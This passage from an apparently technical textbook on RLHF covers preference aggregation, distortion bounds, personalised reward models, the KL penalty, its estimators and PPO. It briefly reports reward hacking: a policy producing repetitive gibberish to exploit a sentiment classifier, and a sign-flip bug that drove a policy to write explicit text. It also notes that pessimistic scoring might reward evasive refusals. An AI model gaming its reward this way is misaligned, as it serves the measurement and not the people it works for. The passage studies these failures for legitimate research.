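Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. This includes the labeller's identity and the goal they had in mind, so a reward model trained on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data has the same problem. The researchers imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This saves the majority a little time, but poorer students may lose their chance of affording college.

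They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats another. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The result follows from the condition in the section on Bradley–Terry that the best scores give every answer as many predicted wins as it actually had. In the example there, C won 80.5% of its comparisons, B 50% and A 19.5%, and their scores were in the same order.

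The Borda count is an 18th-century voting rule and has weaknesses common to voting rules. It uses only an answer's position in each person's ranking, so it ignores how much each person benefits. Labellers can also gain by lying. For example, someone who wants B to win may vote against B's closest rival even when the rival is the better answer in a given pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the count still ranks answers correctly by average benefit when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. This condition is plausible for ordinary carelessness, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions vary far more about one answer than about the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons like these.

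Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a product for everyone, though critics say the rule favours bland answers.

They also point out that many teams take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which changes the voting rule and can change which answer ranks first. In the earlier example, A narrowly beat both B and C, but B beat C almost every time. Fitting all the votes put B first. Keeping only the majority winner of each pair puts A first, because A wins both of its comparisons.

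A real reward model can't score every answer independently, which adds another problem. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer above another that every labeller preferred. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this, which shows only that such cases exist.

### How much the lost information can cost

Inconsistent labelling helps here because people with weak preferences contradict themselves more often, so their votes partly cancel out. Suppose each of the 100 labellers follows a Bradley–Terry curve based on their own benefits. The sixty who gain 1 unit from X now pick it 73% of the time, and the forty who gain 5 units from Y pick it 99.3% of the time. X wins only 44% of the comparisons, and the fit favours Y by 0.24. If we triple every gap, making the labellers more consistent, X wins 57% of the comparisons and is ahead again.

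Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this noise can help. They assume that every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, each user follows their own Bradley–Terry curve, and the number of users is unlimited. A sharpness $s$ sets how consistent the users are. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, which elsewhere stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could get only half the achievable average benefit.

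If each user makes one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. For ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this.

| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
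|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Suppose $s$ is 5, and 1% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and about 0.004 from each of the others. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no one can tell from the comparisons which answer is special. Yet its average benefit is 0.01, about 2.5 times that of any other answer. The limit arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, so a very strong preference raises an answer's share of wins by less than the preference's size would justify.

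Nash learning, which trains directly on pairwise preferences (see the section on Bradley–Terry), achieves the best possible guarantee with or without a limit on KL divergence. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $s$ when KL divergence is limited.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers. Most users get a benefit of 1 from C, a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Labellers mostly compare A and B with C, and C nearly always wins. B gets a few extra wins from the minority, so it scores higher than A. This does harm if the policy cannot move to C because the reference model almost never writes C and the limit on KL divergence keeps the policy near the reference model. Training then moves the policy from A to B, which benefits almost no one.

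The example requires comparisons of answers that the reference model rarely writes. Nobody knows whether RLHF can do this badly when labellers compare the reference model's own samples. A developer who trains on comparisons of other models' answers is closer to the conditions in the example. These are worst cases from constructed populations, so they limit how large the loss can be but don't estimate how large it usually is.

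Slightly richer data could remove much of the problem. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person reveal the mix of preferences in a population when one comparison can't. Labs already collect many comparisons from each labeller, but standard training ignores who made each one. The time a labeller takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is. Most methods designed for diverse preferences still assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong, according to *MixDPO* (2026).

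### Scores with a spread

One response is to keep a single reward model but have it predict a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, with the probability of A beating B equal to

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ suggests that people, or goals, disagree about the answer.

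They tested this on Anthropic's two datasets by measuring the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined share revealed a conflict between the goals, even though the comparisons weren't labeled by goal.

A developer can then train on a pessimistic score, such as the value that an answer's score has only a 1% chance of falling below. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −1.33, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 0.03, so the less disputed answer ranks higher. In a second version of the model, which predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores, switching to the pessimistic score reduced the share of jailbreaks where the harmful response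 scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary reward model.

The benefit came entirely from the pessimism, since without it the new models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one, which failed on 25.1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared scores for existing responses and did not train a policy on those scores. Pessimism might bring back evasive answers, because a refusal to discuss a sensitive subject could have the least disputed score.

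Comparisons also give little information about the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation in the formula changes none of its predictions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by adding coarse quality labels to the comparisons.

### Separate scores for groups and individuals

A more direct response is to score answers separately for each user. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) proves that choosing an answer for each user satisfies at least as many people as choosing one for everyone. If 60% of users always prefer X and 40% always prefer Y, the best single answer satisfies 60% and a personal choice satisfies everyone. But if every user prefers X on 60% of occasions, personal choice gains nothing, because the benefit comes from differences between users, not from inconsistency within each one.

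Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, apply the idea to overlapping groups, such as older users and parents. Their method learns one policy that depends on a user's groups and gives every group the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. In whichever group did worst, distortion relative to that group's best fixed mixture of coffees was 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for Nash learning applied to everyone.

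Serving all four coffees equally often, with no learning, gave a distortion of 1.12. Learning from the pooled comparisons raised average satisfaction but made several groups worse off. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The distortion was 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for no learning, partly because two of the explanations were wrong. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, and neither test involved training a language model. The distortions in both tests are far below the theoretical worst cases.

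Personal reward models have to learn from very little data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) builds each user's score by weighting a few components that all users share, so a new user's answers only have to set the weights. With fewer than ten answers from a user, this method predicted their preferences 10% to 15% better than a single reward model for everyone, while a separate model for each user did poorly.

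Newer results suggest that policies also benefit. In *P-GenRM* (2026), policies with 8 billion parameters trained on personalised scores fitted users' tastes better than models with 70 billion parameters. Such methods usually require data on who made each comparison, though the method in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns shared directions of preference without it.

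A model can fit users' tastes without serving them well. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead uses personal reward models as members of a jury, which preserves several views but still requires a rule for combining them.

### Written rules and the case for averaging

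Developers can also write down how to settle conflicts. InstructGPT's labellers had instructions on which quality to put first, and Meta's threshold did something similar in code. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges responses against a written list of principles. Rules like these are easier to inspect and change than a trade-off implicit in thousands of comparisons. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the principles come from combining people's views, and that someone must still decide what to do when two principles conflict. A model also has to apply the rule correctly, and Meta's safety score missed 45% of unsafe responses.

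Using a single averaged score can be reasonable. Where people largely agree, pooling their comparisons mostly removes noise. For instance, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of similarly hired labellers almost as well as those of the labellers they were trained on. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a result by Shirali and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best single policy for a mixed population is the one that maximises average reward across types of user. Finding that policy may require knowing which type of user made each comparison.

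That result supports averaging benefits, while the standard pipeline in effect counts votes. Counting votes can be defended because nobody can easily check that one person's 5 units are worth five times another person's 1 unit, and because giving more weight to strong preferences would reward people for exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard the neglect of poorer students as a failure, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

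Some answers also affect people other than the user. Someone planning a bank robbery would give a refusal a very low personal score, and that user's comparisons don't include the preferences of the bank's staff. For requests like this, a developer needs a score that doesn't depend on who is asking.

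## The KL penalty: keeping the policy near the reference model

If the policy is trained only to maximize the reward model's score, the best it can do is give the highest-scoring answer every time. If answers A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy always gives C. This would be true even if C led by only 0.001, or if the reward model had scored C too high by mistake. The standard pipeline therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's.

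### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The logarithm is positive for responses that the policy gives more often than the reference model does, and negative for those it gives less often. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat, and each nat corresponds to a factor of $e$.

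If the policy always gives C, which the reference model gives a tenth of the time, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead would make the divergence infinite, because the policy never gives A or B. The standard direction, which averages over the policy's responses, penalizes the policy lightly for dropping answers but heavily for writing things the reference model almost never writes. If the policy always gives a response that has a reference probability of one in a billion, the divergence is 20.7 nats.

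### The objective and its optimum

Training tries to maximise the expected score minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra score the policy must gain to justify moving one nat. The policy that maximises $J$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

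Here $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels out and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

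In the example with $\beta = 1$, we multiply A's probability of 0.6 by 1, B's 0.3 by 2.72 and C's 0.1 by 7.39. This gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the third row below.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
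| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With $\beta = 1$, the starting policy has an objective of 0.50 and the best policy has 0.77. A policy that always gives C has an objective of $2 - 2.30 = -0.30$, which is worse than the starting policy.

Each point of difference in score between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, starting from their odds in the reference model. Two answers with equal scores therefore keep the relative frequency they had in the reference model, so the optimum preserves variety among them. Computing $Z$ requires a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible for a real model, so developers approach the optimum by training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes PPO as one approximate way to do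 so. A later section covers a method that follows from the same formula and needs no separate reward model.

### Reading the formula as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence and rescaling. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum has this form, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. With $\beta = 1$, the scores count as evidence of 7.39 to 1 for C over A. With a smaller $\beta$, the same scores count as stronger evidence.

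On this reading, the penalty does more than guard against the reward model's mistakes. Korbak and colleagues argue that even with a perfect reward model, maximising the score alone would collapse the policy onto one response, and that this would be a loss. They cite reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation and code. They also consider the objection that a user who wants a translation needs only the best one. They reply that a model's spread of probabilities shows how uncertain it is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

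They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, because reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while some methods that minimise a divergence without it work about as well as the standard method. The mathematics doesn't seem to support so strong a conclusion, since both descriptions have the same optimum.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing $\beta$ and doesn't yet explain why, in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the average score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula explains part of this, because its optimum follows the same rule when the policy stays close to the reference model. In the table, the average score rises by 0.26, 0.56 and 1.09 for $\beta = 2$, 1 and 0.5, and the square roots of the divergences are 0.26, 0.54 and 1.03.

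### Training with no penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested the penalty on a task where they knew the true reward. The policy continued passages from books, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive the text was. Without a penalty, the policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" for one passage after another. The classifier gave these continuations an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

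To see how the penalty prevents this, suppose the question about the sky has a fourth answer, a string of gibberish with a reference probability of one in a billion. To become as likely as C, the gibberish would need a score of about 20.4 with $\beta = 1$, but only 3.8 with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore protects only against modest errors by the reward model.

Because they knew the reward, Ziegler and colleagues could also compare PPO's results with those of the optimal policy, which they estimated by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training episodes, as in their main experiments, PPO's policies still scored well below the optimal policy at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only for small divergences, because the reference model's samples have to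 include continuations that are likely under the optimal policy. At a divergence of 10 nats, that takes very roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000, samples for each passage.

### Choosing and adjusting β

A suitable $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores and on the task. Ziegler and colleagues, who rescaled their scores to a variance of 1, used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Even with the same $\beta$, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare.

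For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach it:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, the relative error $e$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 15 nats, $e$ would be 0.5, but the rule caps it at 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates, so a few noisy measurements can't change it much.

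The target KL divergence was 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for vivid descriptions. These continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.42 per token. On average, that makes each token the policy writes about 1.5 times as probable as under the reference model. The divergence adds up over tokens, so the same total over a much longer response would mean a smaller change to each token.

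### The bug that flipped the signs

The KL penalty keeps the text natural, whatever is being rewarded. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy towards low ratings while keeping it close to natural language.

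The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. The policy soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run that had gone wrong, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

### Clipping, entropy bonuses and pretraining data

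PPO also limits change through clipping, which the next section explains. Clipping discourages large steps away from the policy that produced the latest batch of responses, but that policy changes during training. Even if C's probability could rise by at most 20% per batch, it could go from 0.1 to 1 in 13 batches. The KL penalty always measures change from the same reference model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* accordingly describes clipping as a way to keep training stable and the KL penalty as a defence against reward hacking.

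Papers sometimes use "KL penalty" for a penalty that, much like clipping, limits how far the policy moves from the one that just generated the responses. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training collapsed when its baseline had no penalty of this kind and the policy received only occasional rewards. The experiment had no fixed reference model, so it isn't evidence that the policy needs to stay near one.

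An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, over any responses at all. The KL penalty includes such a bonus, as rewriting it shows:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{entropy}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. An entropy bonus alone would make gibberish with a score of 2 exactly as likely as C. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the policy produced more varied gibberish.

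Another option is to also train the policy to predict pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues did this for some InstructGPT models to reduce the loss of skills on standard language tests. The KL penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts, so it protects other abilities less directly.

### How much the penalty matters

Anthropic's researchers set $\beta$ to 0.001 when they trained their 2022 assistant, and thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the score by less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 changes a predicted win rate from 50% to 52.5%.

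With such a small $\beta$, the optimum would be close to total collapse, because a lead of only 0.02 points multiplies the odds by about 485 million. The policy must have stayed far from that optimum mainly because training took limited steps and then stopped. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. The later section on over-optimisation covers whether the penalty improves the answers.

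This is consistent with the gibberish result. Anthropic's reward model was trained on comparisons of whole replies, so it was probably much harder to fool with gibberish than a small classifier trained on product reviews. How much the penalty matters depends on how badly the reward can go wrong and how long training continues.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from responses that the policy has just written. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, discussed three estimates, now known as $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$:

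$$k_1 = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The table applies them to the best policy for $\beta = 1$, whose true divergence is 0.30.

| Estimate | If the sample is A | If it is B | If it is C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
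| $k_1$ | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| $k_2$ | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| $k_3$ | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The first estimate, $k_1$, is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though a KL divergence never is. The second is less noisy but slightly wrong on average. The third, $k_3$, looks best because it is right on average, never negative and the least noisy here. It adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$ to $k_1$, a term that averages zero and tends to cancel the noise. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that $k_3$ can have infinite variance when the two models differ greatly on rare responses. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes another way to reduce the noise, Rao–Blackwellisation.

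### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

A developer can use these estimates in two ways. The original recipe subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward, and the algorithm then treats the result like any other reward. GRPO, the alternative to PPO mentioned earlier, instead adds $\beta k_3$ directly to the loss, which software differentiates to get the gradient. Its designers cited Schulman's point that $k_3$ is right on average. But differentiating an accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily give the right gradient, which is what training needs.

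Changing the policy affects the divergence by changing the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each response and how often the policy gives each response. Software that differentiates an estimate treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the second effect. For $k_1$, the first effect averages zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. Using $k_1$ as a loss therefore only adds noise to the gradient, even though its average value is correct.

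Each version of the penalty pushes down the log-probability of a sampled response with a strength given by a coefficient, where a negative coefficient pushes it up. The coefficients for the same policy are:

| Version | Coefficient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward, or $k_2$ as a loss | $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| $k_3$ as a loss | $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ | −1.15 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
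| $k_1$ as a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row gives the correct gradient when the responses come from the current policy. So $k_2$ works as a loss even though its average value is wrong, while $k_1$ and $k_3$ don't work. Liu and colleagues present the match between the two versions in that row as a new result, but Tang and Munos had derived the same gradient for both four months earlier in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025).

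The coefficient for $k_3$ is close to the correct one only when the two models give a response similar probabilities. If training has raised a response's probability from one in a billion to 0.5, the correct coefficient is 20, but the one for $k_3$ is just under 1, so the pull back towards the reference model is far too weak. If training has lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the correct coefficient is −6.2, but the one for $k_3$ is −499, which can cause a very large update on the rare occasions when that response is sampled.

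Tang and Munos show that differentiating $k_3$ in fact reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Training then heads for a different policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - r(x, y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities for A, B and C are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The difference is much larger for the gibberish answer. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gibberish scores 3, it gets a probability of about 0.02% under the intended penalty and about 95% under this one. In practice, the policy would first have to come across the gibberish, which is unlikely at one chance in a billion.

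These calculations treat a response as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Tang and Munos identify a second error: many programs calculate a separate loss for each token and ignore how that token affects the divergence later in the response. For instance, an unusual opening word can lead to a sentence on which the policy and the reference model disagree at every token. Subtracting the full penalty for the response from its reward accounts for these later effects.

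### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Using $k_1$ as a loss gave almost the same results as using no penalty, as the theory predicts. With $k_2$ as a loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with $k_3$, and its rewards varied less.

In larger tests, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Training collapsed fully or partly at every $\beta$ they tried when $k_3$ was in the reward, and several runs were unstable when $k_1$ was used as a loss. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward, and also with $k_3$ as a loss, even though its gradient is wrong.

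Of these two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward gave better results. At $\beta = 0.05$, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the advantage averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but it didn't consistently help more on subjects outside the training.

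When training uses responses from a slightly older copy of the policy, as it often does, none of these versions of the penalty gives the exact gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reweight the samples to correct this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) offers a version that reports the value of $k_3$ but trains with the gradient of $k_2$. This fixes the error from differentiating $k_3$, but the gradient is still biased when the samples are old.

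### Training recipes without the penalty

Some developers avoid these problems by removing the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for training models to reason, removes it because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses the same recipe and gives the same reason for omitting the penalty.

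This argument is convincing for mathematics, where a program can check a strange-looking solution as reliably as a familiar one. It is much weaker for conversation, where the reward model learned only from the kinds of replies labellers compared. The supporting experiments also come mostly from tasks with a clear measure of success. Shah and colleagues, who used a program to check answers, found that lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), adding or removing the penalty made no noticeable difference to training.

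The penalty can still help keep training stable when a program checks the answers. Shah and colleagues also trained a model on responses from copies of the policy that were several updates old, which is common in large runs because it reduces waiting time. Some of these runs were unstable without a penalty, and a $\beta$ of only 0.005 stabilized them. They note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, keeps a penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the policy can move far from its starting point in stages.

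*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) instead limits how far the model's probabilities for the text of the questions can drift, leaving its answers free to change. Over 1,000 training steps, this method consistently did better than ordinary GRPO, but it could still collapse suddenly late in training.

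## How PPO trains the policy

Developers can't compute the best policy directly, so they train towards it, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for general reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

### The four networks

PPO training for a language model normally uses four networks:

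| Network | What it does | Does it change during this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Gives each token's original probability, for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No |
| Value model | Predicts how much reward is still to come, from an unfinished response | Yes |

This stage adds a value model. The reward model scores only complete responses, and that score alone doesn't show how much each token contributed. The value model helps by estimating the final score at each token, based on the response so far.

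Four large networks take up a lot of memory. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work with openly available models. Even on machines with eight H100 GPUs, they had to move the reference model and the reward model off the GPUs to train a policy of only 6.9 billion parameters.

### From prompts to token rewards

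Each InstructGPT training step used a batch of 512 prompts, with one sampled response per prompt. The reward model scored the responses, and the reference model gave the probabilities needed for the KL penalty.

PPO treats each token as a separate action with its own reward. The KL penalty applies at every token, and the score arrives at the last one:

$$R_t = -\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

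Suppose answer C, with a score of 2, is three tokens long and its last token is the marker that ends the response. Some way into training, the policy has become more likely to write it. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are:

| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.41 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 |
| End marker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

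The rewards add up to 1.41, which is the score minus the penalty for the whole response. A token would earn a small bonus if the policy were less likely than the reference model to write it.

### Values and advantages

The *value* of an unfinished response is the average total reward still to come if the policy continues from there. The *advantage* of a token is how much higher that average is when the policy writes that token next than when it samples the next token as usual.

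Suppose that at the start of training the policy gives three whole answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that their scores are 0, 1 and 2. The average score is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. Training lowers A's probability and raises those of B and C.

Subtracting the value from the scores removes most of the noise in training without changing the gradient on average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising every answer equally has no effect. But training uses only a sample of answers. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so they could just as well be 100, 101 and 102. Without the subtraction, every sampled answer would then get a large push upwards, and the small differences between the pushes would emerge only after a great many samples. Subtracting the value also removes this dependence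 on the zero point.

Nobody knows the true advantages, so PPO estimates them from the value model's predictions. The usual method comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It begins with the surprise at each token, which is the reward received plus the change in predicted value:

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

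Here $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$, and the prediction after the last token is zero. The estimated advantage adds up this surprise and all the later ones, with less weight on those further away:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

(The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language model training usually leaves that out.)

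Say the value model predicts 0.6 before the first token of answer C, 0.9 after it and 1.5 after the second. The surprises and advantages are then:

| Token | Surprise, or advantage with λ = 0 | Advantage with λ = 0.95 | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| End marker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the first token gets a negative advantage even though the response scored 2, because the value model's prediction rose by only 0.3 after that token, less than the KL penalty of 0.41. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the total reward from that token onward minus the value model's prediction before it. This is right on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisy because it depends on everything later in the response.

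A low $\lambda$ reduces noise but lets the value model's errors bias the training. Schulman and colleagues considered this bias more dangerous than noise, because more samples average out noise but don't correct bias. Stiennon and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both set $\lambda$ to 0.95, close to 1, where the noise is greatest.

The value model trains alongside the policy. Its loss is the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that the responses actually earned.

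### The clipped objective

Sampling responses is slow, so PPO makes several updates with each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of the change with the *probability ratio*:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

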